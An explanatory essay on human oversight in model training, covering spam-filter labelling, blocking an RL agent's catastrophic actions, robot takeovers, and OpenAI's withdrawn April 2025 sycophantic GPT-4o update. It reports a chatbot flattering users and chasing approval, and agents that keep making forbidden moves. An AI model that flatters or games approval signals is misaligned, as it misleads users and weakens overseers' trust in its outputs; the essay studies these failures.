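# Human involvement in model training: oversight, accountability, trust and cost

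## What people do while a model is being trained

Machine learning builds computer programs, called models, from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Training fits a model to the examples. Most of this work is automatic, but people choose the examples, label them with the right answers, correct mistakes, compare results and decide whether to continue. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) reviews human involvement at each step and attributes its appeal to the complementary strengths of people and machines.

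Developers and regulators often cite human involvement as a reason to trust a system. Whether it is a good reason depends on what the people involved can do, which varies greatly during training.

### The training loop of a spam filter

Suppose a small company trains a spam filter on 10,000 of its own emails. The filter is a list of words, each with a number called a weight. To score a message, the program adds up the weights of its words, adds a fixed starting value, and converts the total z into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Say "prize" has a weight of 1.2, "meeting" has a weight of −0.8, every other word has a weight of 0, and the starting value is −0.4. An email headed "Prize committee meeting" then has a total of 0 and a spam probability of 50%.

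A labeller (a person who attaches correct answers to training data) marks this email as legitimate. The program subtracts its score from the correct answer, which is 0 for legitimate mail and 1 for spam, and shifts the starting value and the weight of each word in the email by a small fraction of the difference. If the fraction is 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × (0 − 0.5), or −0.05. The weight of "prize" drops to 1.15, the weight of "meeting" to −0.85 and the starting value to −0.45, so the same email now scores 46%. The program repeats this step many thousands of times. This cycle, in which the model produces outputs, a signal about them comes back and the program adjusts the model, is called the training loop.

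Staff can enter the loop at seven points.

| Point of entry | What the person sees | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | The mail archive, before any model exists | Which mailboxes, years and languages the filter learns from | The run, if they can withhold the data |
| Labelling | One email at a time | The answer attached to that email | Nothing |
| Answering the model's queries | Only the emails that the program selects | The answers to those emails | Nothing |
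| Correcting outputs | An email in the wrong folder | The place of that email and, if corrections feed into training, a little of the filter's later behaviour | Nothing beyond that one error |
| Comparing outputs | Two versions of an output side by side | Which version earns the higher score | Nothing |
| Blocking actions | An action about to happen, such as the deletion of an email | Whether it happens and, if vetoes feed into training, what the filter learns from it | That action, but not the run |
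| Approving or stopping a run | Summary results, such as the error rate on emails kept out of training | The settings, the data and the decision to release | The whole run |

Comparing outputs doesn't work well for a plain spam filter, because its output is a single number. Comparison would be useful if the filter also wrote a sentence explaining why it had set an email aside. Raters, people who judge or compare a model's outputs, could then pick the better of two explanations. Chatbot developers rely on such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a second model's predictions of what raters prefer. Blocking the filter's actions only matters if it can act on real mail while it is still learning.

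The people who read the emails must rely on someone else to stop the run, and that person mostly looks at averages. This is a weakness because averages can hide failures. If 1% of the company's mail is in Portuguese, the filter can get every Portuguese email wrong and still have an overall error rate of 3%.

### Active learning

Labels cost money, while unlabelled email is plentiful. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by having the program select the examples that a person should label next. In the usual version, the company labels perhaps 200 emails and trains a first filter on them. The program scores the other 9,800 and sends the labeller those with scores closest to 50%. It then retrains the filter on the enlarged set and scores the rest again. Another version trains several filters and selects the emails on which they give different results. Picking a whole batch at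 once tends to produce near-duplicates, so batch methods also select for variety.

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes people in active learning as "data-labeling oracles" because the system chooses which items they label. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) distinguishes three arrangements by who is in control. The system is in control in active learning, while in interactive machine learning, such as RLHF, people work closely with the system and supply information often. In machine teaching, experts in the subject direct the learning, and they need no technical training to do so. For example, a mail clerk might split the problem into invoices, newsletters and fraud, and teach the system each one in turn.

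Active learning also gives the labeller a skewed view. An employee who sees only borderline emails cannot tell how often the filter is right overall. A fraudulent invoice that scores 2% will not come up, because the program selects only emails with borderline scores. Checking the filter therefore also requires labelling a random sample of its decisions, which is the kind of work active learning is meant to save.

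Ordinary users also help train models, often without knowing it. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, pointed out that anyone who marks an email as spam online is one of many humans in the loop of a learning system. He called this active learning, but under the stricter definition it is correction, because the user, not the program, chose the email.

### Teaching, supervising and approving

Oversight is a person's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. Teaching a model means supplying the signal it learns from, which a person can do without knowing what the model has learned. A supervisor needs that knowledge and the power to act on it. The same person may do both jobs, but the labeller in the example only teaches. A manager who halts the run after reading the error rates is supervising without teaching.

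Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for oversight that really reduces risk:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see when to act and how;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it through;
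- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

A person who can only observe fails the first condition, and so does a person with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A "report spam" button would also be a pseudo-option if the company never used the reports in training. Boredom can undermine the third condition, because attention drifts when nothing happens for hours. Pressure from other people can also undermine it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of an overseer under threat, whose actions someone else in effect controls.

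A third activity is approving what a model does once it is in use. When the filter is finished, a clerk may go through the quarantine folder and release emails one by one. Each approval affects only one email and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A change in training affects every later email, including those nobody will ever look at, but the person making the change can't see those emails yet. Approval becomes less reliable when there are too many requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) who get so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers can also use these interactions for further training, so a careless approval may affect how the next version of the model behaves.

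Researchers disagree about how much of training counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters but not making engineering decisions, even when the same person does both. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more broadly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their framework, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient exercises real-time oversight, and a designer who watches for declining performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system exercises systemic oversight. A compliance officer who orders retraining in response to patients' reports belongs to another layer of oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take the narrowest view in *Humanwashing*, that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

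The wider view seems more useful for training, provided that the model is retrained because someone looked for a problem. Gaube and colleagues also require oversight to be deliberate, with people assigned to the role and trained for it. Neither labelling alone nor a user clicking "spam" meets that requirement.

### Who answers for the result

Suppose the filter sends a job application to the junk folder and the applicant loses her chance. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain such a decision and bear consequences for it. This definition comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then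 face consequences, which can be as informal as bad publicity, but without that possibility the actor is only providing information.

This definition excludes transparency and participation, which people often mistake for accountability. A company can publish its error rates without any particular body examining them. Bovens classes consultation, a form of participation, as an input to a decision before it is made, with no justification, judgement or consequences attached. Labelling fits that description well, since a hundred employees can label the company's mail without giving the applicant anyone to complain to.

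*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. The responsible party is whoever develops or operates the system, and the forum may be a manager who reviews the developers' work, a stakeholder group that commissions an audit, or a regulator. Kun adds a last step, updating the system, reasoning that accountability is meant to improve future conduct. For the spam filter, this would mean training it again with misfiled applications among the examples.

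Rahwan saw two main functions for a human in the loop, which are to spot and correct misbehaviour and to be accountable for it. The accountable person may be the operator of a drone or, over a much longer cycle, the programmers of an autonomous vehicle. A person can be accountable without being able to correct the system. For example, a company may name an employee as responsible for a filter that he cannot inspect or change, and he will then be blamed for errors he could not have prevented.

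### Trust and calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, the behaviour that may result from it. An employee who never opens the junk folder is relying on the spam filter, perhaps because they trust it or perhaps because they are too busy to look.

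Researchers measure trust with questionnaires or by observing behaviour. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) mentions one questionnaire that has separate questions about how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Behavioural studies often count how many times users follow a system's advice. Both methods measure users' trust, which can differ widely from how trustworthy the system is.

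Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system actually performs. Suppose the spam filter is right about 80% of the time, so it makes about 200 mistakes in every 1,000 emails. One employee believes it is 95% accurate, so she expects only 50 mistakes and seldom checks the junk folder. A colleague believes it is 60% accurate, so he expects 400 mistakes, rereads everything, and may switch off a filter that would have saved him time. Perceived accuracy, a user's estimate of how often the system is right, is about 15 points too high in her case and 20 points too low in his. Lee and See call her error overtrust and his distrust.

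So more trust is not always an improvement. A training session that raises the second employee's estimate of the filter's accuracy from 60% to 80% makes it correct. One that raises somebody else's from 80% to 95% does harm, although a questionnaire would show a rise in trust in both cases. An average can also mislead. If two-thirds of the mail is advertising, which the filter sorts with 95% accuracy, and one-third is invoices, which it sorts with 50% accuracy, its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who expects 80% accuracy on all email is right on average, but trusts the filter too little with advertising and too much with invoices.

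*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) dates interest in calibrated trust to human-factors research of the 1980s, which aimed to help people operate automatic machinery. Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual test for calibrated trust today is to make a tool more or less trustworthy and measure whether people's reliance on it changes.

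### How "human in the loop" came to mean several things

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from the remote and automatic control of machines. In such a system, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to motors or valves, forming a literal loop. Wilson and colleagues point to an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers that extends this loop to a human supervisor, who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. As cockpits became more automatic, aviation researchers took up the same concerns and asked how pilots could stay aware enough of the situation to take over.

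Writers on autonomous weapons turned the phrase "human in the loop" into a scale. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, a person can override the weapon's actions, and with a human out of the loop, it acts without human input. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) applies the same scale to flight and notes that human approval of every action suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory.

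In machine learning, the phrase "human in the loop" covers much weaker forms of involvement. A human is in the training loop whenever training uses a person's judgement, and Mitchell and colleagues' definition includes people who only label data. They trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation it means a person who must prevent unintended harm, in weapons a person who must authorise serious actions, and in machine learning a person whose input helps to train the model. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" may mean any of these, and a reader who has the weapons sense in mind will assume a power of veto that a labeller does not have. Wilson and colleagues advise asking first whether the human is involved during training or when the system makes decisions.

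Human work also takes time and money. The return on human effort is the gain in a system's performance divided by the work that people put in to obtain it. If ten hours of labelling raise the spam filter's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the return is one percentage point per hour; if the next ten hours raise it only to 92%, the return has fallen to a fifth of that. Four questions therefore apply to any case of human involvement in training:

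1. What could the person see, and what could they stop?
2. Who answers for the result?
3. What happened to trust, and did it match the system's real performance?
4. What did the involvement cost?

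## A person who blocks an agent's dangerous actions while it learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. This is risky outside a simulation, because an agent normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid that mistake. A person can reduce this risk by watching the agent and blocking dangerous actions before they take effect.

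Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this approach on Atari video games in *Trial without Error* (2017). The experiment is still useful despite its age and simple agents, because the researchers recorded how much human work it took and estimated how much would be needed for harder tasks.

### How the blocking worked

Saunders and colleagues let the overseer decide what counted as a catastrophe, meaning any action that is unacceptable even at the start of training. A self-driving car may go too slowly while it learns, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Training then followed these steps:

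1. The agent proposed an action, such as moving its paddle down. The game ran slowly enough for a person to keep up.
2. The person looked at the screen and the proposed action. If the action was safe, it went through to the game.
3. If the action was catastrophic, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward.
4. The program saved what was on the screen, the proposed action and the person's decision.
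5. After 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and used the saved decisions to train a second model, the Blocker, to recognise catastrophic actions.
6. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so the researchers preferred a low threshold, which they could raise if the agent could not learn the game.

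Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined one for each of three games. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the authors watched the agents play.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, oversight made catastrophes much rarer but did not eliminate them.

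The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing it, and these agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agents seem to have forgotten what the penalties taught them. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen is no longer penalized for going there, and continued training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. Penalties therefore cannot replace blocking, at least for agents that keep learning.

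The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents that had not been used to train it, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A few hours of human judgement could therefore protect many agents, if the danger is as simple as entering a forbidden zone.

### Why rare catastrophes take more human work

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the overseer has to sit through all the safe actions that come between them. Saunders and colleagues put this into a formula:

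C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total human time, t is the time per judgement, ρ is the number of steps per catastrophic step, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, each judgement took 0.8 seconds, one step in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

The agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and catastrophic attempts fell to about one step in 100,000. If attempts had been that rare from the start, a person would have had to watch around the clock for about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

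Suppose that training a Blocker requires 1,000 catastrophic examples and that the overseer takes half a second to judge each step. If 1 step in 100 is catastrophic, the overseer must judge 100,000 steps, which takes about 14 hours. If 1 step in 100,000 is catastrophic, the overseer must judge 100 million steps, which takes about 13,900 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work. The overseer spends the extra time confirming that safe actions are safe.

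A careful agent takes more human time to supervise than a reckless one. This is awkward because the accidents that people most want to prevent are usually rare. More complex games also take longer to explore. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge would need at least a year of human time, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall off. In the conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) called having a person ready to intervene at all times "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

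The formula also treats the number of examples as fixed, although a wider variety of dangers would require more. But Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the work. Developers could use an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour. They could also call the overseer only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, which is a form of active learning. That would save many hours, but the program that decides when to call would then have to detect every new kind of danger.

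### Sharing a few people among many robots

Companies that run fleets of robots have a similar problem, because they employ far fewer supervisors than robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide the supervisors' time. To compare methods, they introduced the return on human effort, which they defined for a fleet as:

Return = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the fleet's total reward, and H the total time people spend helping robots. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks with 50,000 time steps of human help. Hoque and colleagues count human time in hundreds of steps, so H is 500 and the return is about 1. If the robots complete the same number of tasks with half the help, the return is about 2.

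Unlike the simpler ratio used for the spam filter, this measure also counts tasks that the robots could already do. A more serious limitation is that H includes only time spent helping. A supervisor who watches for a whole shift without intervening adds nothing to H, although the company has to pay for the shift.

In Hoque and colleagues' own method, a program ranks the robots in this order:

1. Robots that are stuck, for example because they have fallen over. They achieve nothing until somebody resets them.
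2. Robots in situations where their control model is uncertain. The program compares the outputs of several versions of the model and treats large differences as a sign of uncertainty.
3. Robots at risk of getting stuck, according to another model that has learned from past failures.

Each free supervisor goes to the highest-ranked robot that has no helper and stays for a minimum time, so that people don't constantly switch robots. Early in training, the program leaves stuck robots idle for a while, because supervisors can teach more by steering the robots that are still working than by resetting ones that will soon fall again.

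Hoque and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated robots, which had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in one hand. It achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with. In both walking tasks the return was highest with ten supervisors, and the robots performed about as well with 25 supervisors as with 50. A single supervisor spent the whole time resetting robots, because they failed faster than one person could reset them.

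The results for the cube were less convincing. When Hoque and colleagues later tested the robots without human steering, those trained with randomly assigned helpers completed about 7,400 tasks, compared with 6,000 for those trained with the ranking.

These simulations also differ greatly from human supervision, since the "supervisors" were fully trained programs. In a physical test, two people helped four robot arms push a small cube around a table, and the ranking had only a small advantage. One reason was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which made the robots appear uncertain when they needed no help.

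### Robots trained with human takeovers

Many research groups now train real robots with human intervention. Besides blocking movements, the operator usually takes the controls, steers the robot out of trouble and then returns control to it. The robot learns from the operator's actions.

Recent studies often compare their results with HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator first demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from. Robots trained this way learned to insert memory cards, put together a shelf and fit a car dashboard. They succeeded in 100% of trials on every task. Training mostly took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, but six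 hours for fitting a timing belt. Robots that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average.

When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with extra demonstrations, 200 in all, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task. Flipping an object in a pan still worked every time, so the value of the corrections depends on the task.

Training time is not the same as human work. It includes pauses and computation, and the operator's hands are on the controls for only part of it. A more recent comparison makes it possible to estimate that part. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports averages for HIL-SERL and a newer method, PACT, on the same five tasks:

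| | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Estimated hands-on time | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |

The last row multiplies the training time by the share of steps under human control, so it is only a rough estimate. It suggests that PACT got better results with about half the hands-on work. HIL-SERL's success rate is far below the 100% that Luo and colleagues reported, but the tasks and training times differed, which is a good reason not to compare success rates across studies.

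Preparation can take as long as the takeovers. In *Res-HIL* (2026), recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 minutes for inserting a vent and an hour for handling a cable.

Larger projects start with a general model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. For the boxes, each of two rounds of training used 600 trials without human intervention and 360 with it. An operator would have spent 60 hours per round watching and correcting if every trial with intervention had lasted ten minutes, the time limit in the tests. After training, the robots folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the limit, and their output per hour had doubled.

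Amin and colleagues trained the same model to fold T-shirts and shorts without takeovers, and its success rate rose above 90% after one round. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Amin and colleagues also list resetting the scene among the jobs their system leaves to people.

Developers can get more from each intervention by letting many robots learn from it. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends its experience and the operators' corrections to a central program, which returns an updated model to all the robots. Performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries. A single shared model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of robot operation. The human work required depends on how many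 operators share the fleet and how often they step in.

Other developers are also trying to reduce the operator's role, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Blocker. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a program that makes some of the interventions itself. It cut human interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6% compared with HIL-SERL on five tasks. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), adapts the timing and type of help as the robot improves and keeps a human override for safety. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on five of six tasks, robots with automatic interventions reached 100% success at least as quickly as robots with human ones. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that learn together without additional expert control of their actions.

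These results suggest that human takeovers are often a temporary aid to learning, which developers will remove once a program can do the same job more cheaply. A company that says its robots were "trained with human oversight" may therefore be describing oversight that ended before the robots reached their present form.

### How strong this form of oversight is

Blocking is arguably the strongest form of oversight during training. The overseer in the Atari experiment saw every action in advance and could replace any of them, whereas a labeller can only influence what a model does later. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseer had both causal power and epistemic access.

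Blocking only works if a person recognises the danger before the action takes effect. Saunders and colleagues made this easy by choosing catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone, so the overseer needs no skill at the game. It would be harder to block the actions that lose a point, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing on the screen looks alarming to a beginner.

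The action must also be slow enough for a person to block. Saunders and colleagues could slow down a video game, but a person supervising a robot can't slow down a falling object. When Luo and colleagues trained a robot to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, they relied on demonstrations recorded beforehand because live correction was impractical.

Many human takeovers of robots come too late to prevent a failure. In *ALOE* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot is about to drop or damage a phone, which is close to what Saunders and colleagues had in mind. If the robot simply fails at the task, the operator recreates the situation afterwards and demonstrates a better action, which teaches the robot but doesn't prevent the original failure.

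*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) shows operators a preview of the path that the robot's hand is about to follow, to give them more warning so they can take over before it makes an error. The preview should help with visible mistakes, such as reaching for the wrong object, but operators still have to predict for themselves what will happen when the hand arrives, such as whether a glass will break.

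People also have to stay alert. In the illustrative example above, with 1 catastrophic step in 100,000, an overseer would see a catastrophe about once every 14 hours of watching. Hoque and colleagues note that human supervisors get tired and cannot follow many robots at once, but their model assumes that supervisors are always fully aware of the situation and can switch between robots instantly.

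Having a program choose which robot needs attention reduces the strain on the supervisor, who may never see a danger the program misses. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with several robots working in parallel, which produced more than twice as many human corrections as a single robot in the same time. It treats a busier operator as a sign of efficiency, which makes sense for collecting training data, but a busy operator has less time to notice problems elsewhere.

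Teaching and protecting can also conflict. Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore, and they warn against repeated long interventions that carry the robot to success. An operator who follows this advice will deliberately let the robot make some mistakes. That is reasonable when the robot is handling a memory card, but less so when a person is standing next to it.

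Human takeovers don't always improve on what the robot was doing. Amin and colleagues observe that interventions disrupt the robot's work and that their quality varies even among experts, but their training method treats every human correction as a good action. *ROVE* (2026) instead treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples when training humanoid robots, which are harder to steer remotely.

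A falling number of takeovers, which developers often present as progress, may mean that the robot has improved or that the operator has come to trust it too much and is missing its errors. Luo and colleagues measured performance separately by running 100 test trials for nearly every task after training. Success rates can still miss dangerous behavior, since a robot can complete a task after a movement that nearly injured someone.

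The developer decides how fast the robot moves, how many robots each person watches and when the alarm sounds, so the operator should not be the only one responsible for a missed danger.

Blocking works best against dangers that are easy to see and can be averted at the last moment. It works less well against harm that builds up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable. To prevent that kind of harm, the person needs to be able to stop the whole training run.

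## Raters, users and testers: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter its users, and withdrew the update within days. A single undeserved compliment does little damage, but someone who consults a chatbot every day and is always told they are right may act on a bad idea or refuse to make up after a quarrel.

People had been involved throughout. Some gave the feedback that shaped the model, some tried the update before its general release, and some tested it by hand. OpenAI later published two accounts of what went wrong, from which readers can work out what each group contributed.

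### How comparisons become a score

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers need a score for every answer it writes. No simple formula can tell how good a piece of advice is. People can judge advice, but not often enough to score every answer during training. RLHF therefore uses human judgement indirectly:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
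2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a number that predicts what raters will prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The Blocker in the Atari experiments worked in the same way. A person made a limited number of judgements, and a model then took over the judging.

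The reward model turns two scores into a prediction with this formula, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a plan to open a café and has mistaken the monthly rent for the yearly rent. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out the mistake. The reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, so it predicts a 27% chance that a rater will prefer A. The rater prefers A. As with the spam filter, the program subtracts the prediction from the result, which gives 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, and adjusts the scores by a small fraction of that difference. If the fraction is a tenth, A's score rises to 0.573 and B's falls to 1.427, which raises the predicted chance that a rater will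 prefer A to 30%.

In practice, the program changes weights that affect the scores of many answers, so this one choice also raises the scores of other answers that resemble A. If 70% of raters prefer the praise, repeated corrections will move A's lead towards about 0.85, the lead that gives a probability of 70%. The reward model has no information about the raters' reasons. Some raters may have overlooked the rent, while others may have noticed the mistake but liked the friendlier tone.

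Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without defining a backflip mathematically.

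Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. They also found that comparisons had to continue throughout training. In tests with simulated raters, a reward model that received comparisons only at the beginning learned only part of the goal. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

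### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

Christiano and colleagues did not report how many contractors took part or how often they agreed, but suggested that inconsistency between contractors might be one reason human comparisons were sometimes less useful than simulated ones.

OpenAI gave much more detail when it applied the method to written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that learned from about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers by the model. OpenAI found them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them on four criteria:

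- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were violent or political;
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers;
- how well they answered sensitive requests themselves;
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the sensitive texts and the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These cutoffs were flexible, and the final choice was partly subjective. Such a test favours people who already share the researchers' judgement.

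Even so, the selected raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for a complex task, and researchers in an earlier project on summarising text had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Still, in about one comparison in four, the preferred answer depended on who was rating.

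The training data showed few of these disagreements because, to save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a request, producing 6 to 36 pairs, so one person's taste could affect many comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose comparisons it had learned from, and 69.6% of those by other raters.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of its raters, who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, as well as their own, since they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model because they supplied most of the requests. The raters usually could not see how a customer would use an answer, so they had to guess what would help.

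The instructions also changed what the raters rewarded. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user first. When they evaluated the finished model, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is "what we really care about". The researchers suspected that telling raters to reward humility had led them to favour cautious answers and made the model too hesitant. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was because the training data contained few questions with false premises.

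Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. RLHF has since become a standard method for training chatbots, although companies combine raters' preferences with other signals.

### What OpenAI added to training

The April 2025 update changed GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI had introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI explained the failure briefly on 29 April 2025 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025) called the April account "relatively thin" but compared the May account to a good report on a service outage.

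This kind of flattery is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI, the April update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), and whether users like them. Engineers set the weight of each signal. For the April update, they added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. They also changed how the model remembers past conversations and gave it more recent data.

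Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the café example the correction scores one point higher than the praise on the primary signal, while the praise scores 1.5 points higher on users' clicks. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have 10%, the correction scores 0.75 points higher overall. If each has half the weight, the praise comes out 0.25 points ahead, so the model's behaviour reverses even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

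OpenAI did not publish the real weights or explain how much of the primary signal came from paid raters. It called its explanation an early assessment, so it is not certain that the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem. OpenAI's April account gave a more general reason, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What the tests and testers found

Before a release, OpenAI runs several kinds of tests, including offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared tasks such as mathematics and conversation without involving the public. The April update generally did well on these, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, not harm to ordinary users from a model that agreed with them too much.

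OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The users who received the update seemed to like it. But this was weak evidence that the update was not flattering them, because OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, direct comparisons and usage, and a model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on these measures.

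OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model at length, in what the company internally called a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during this testing.

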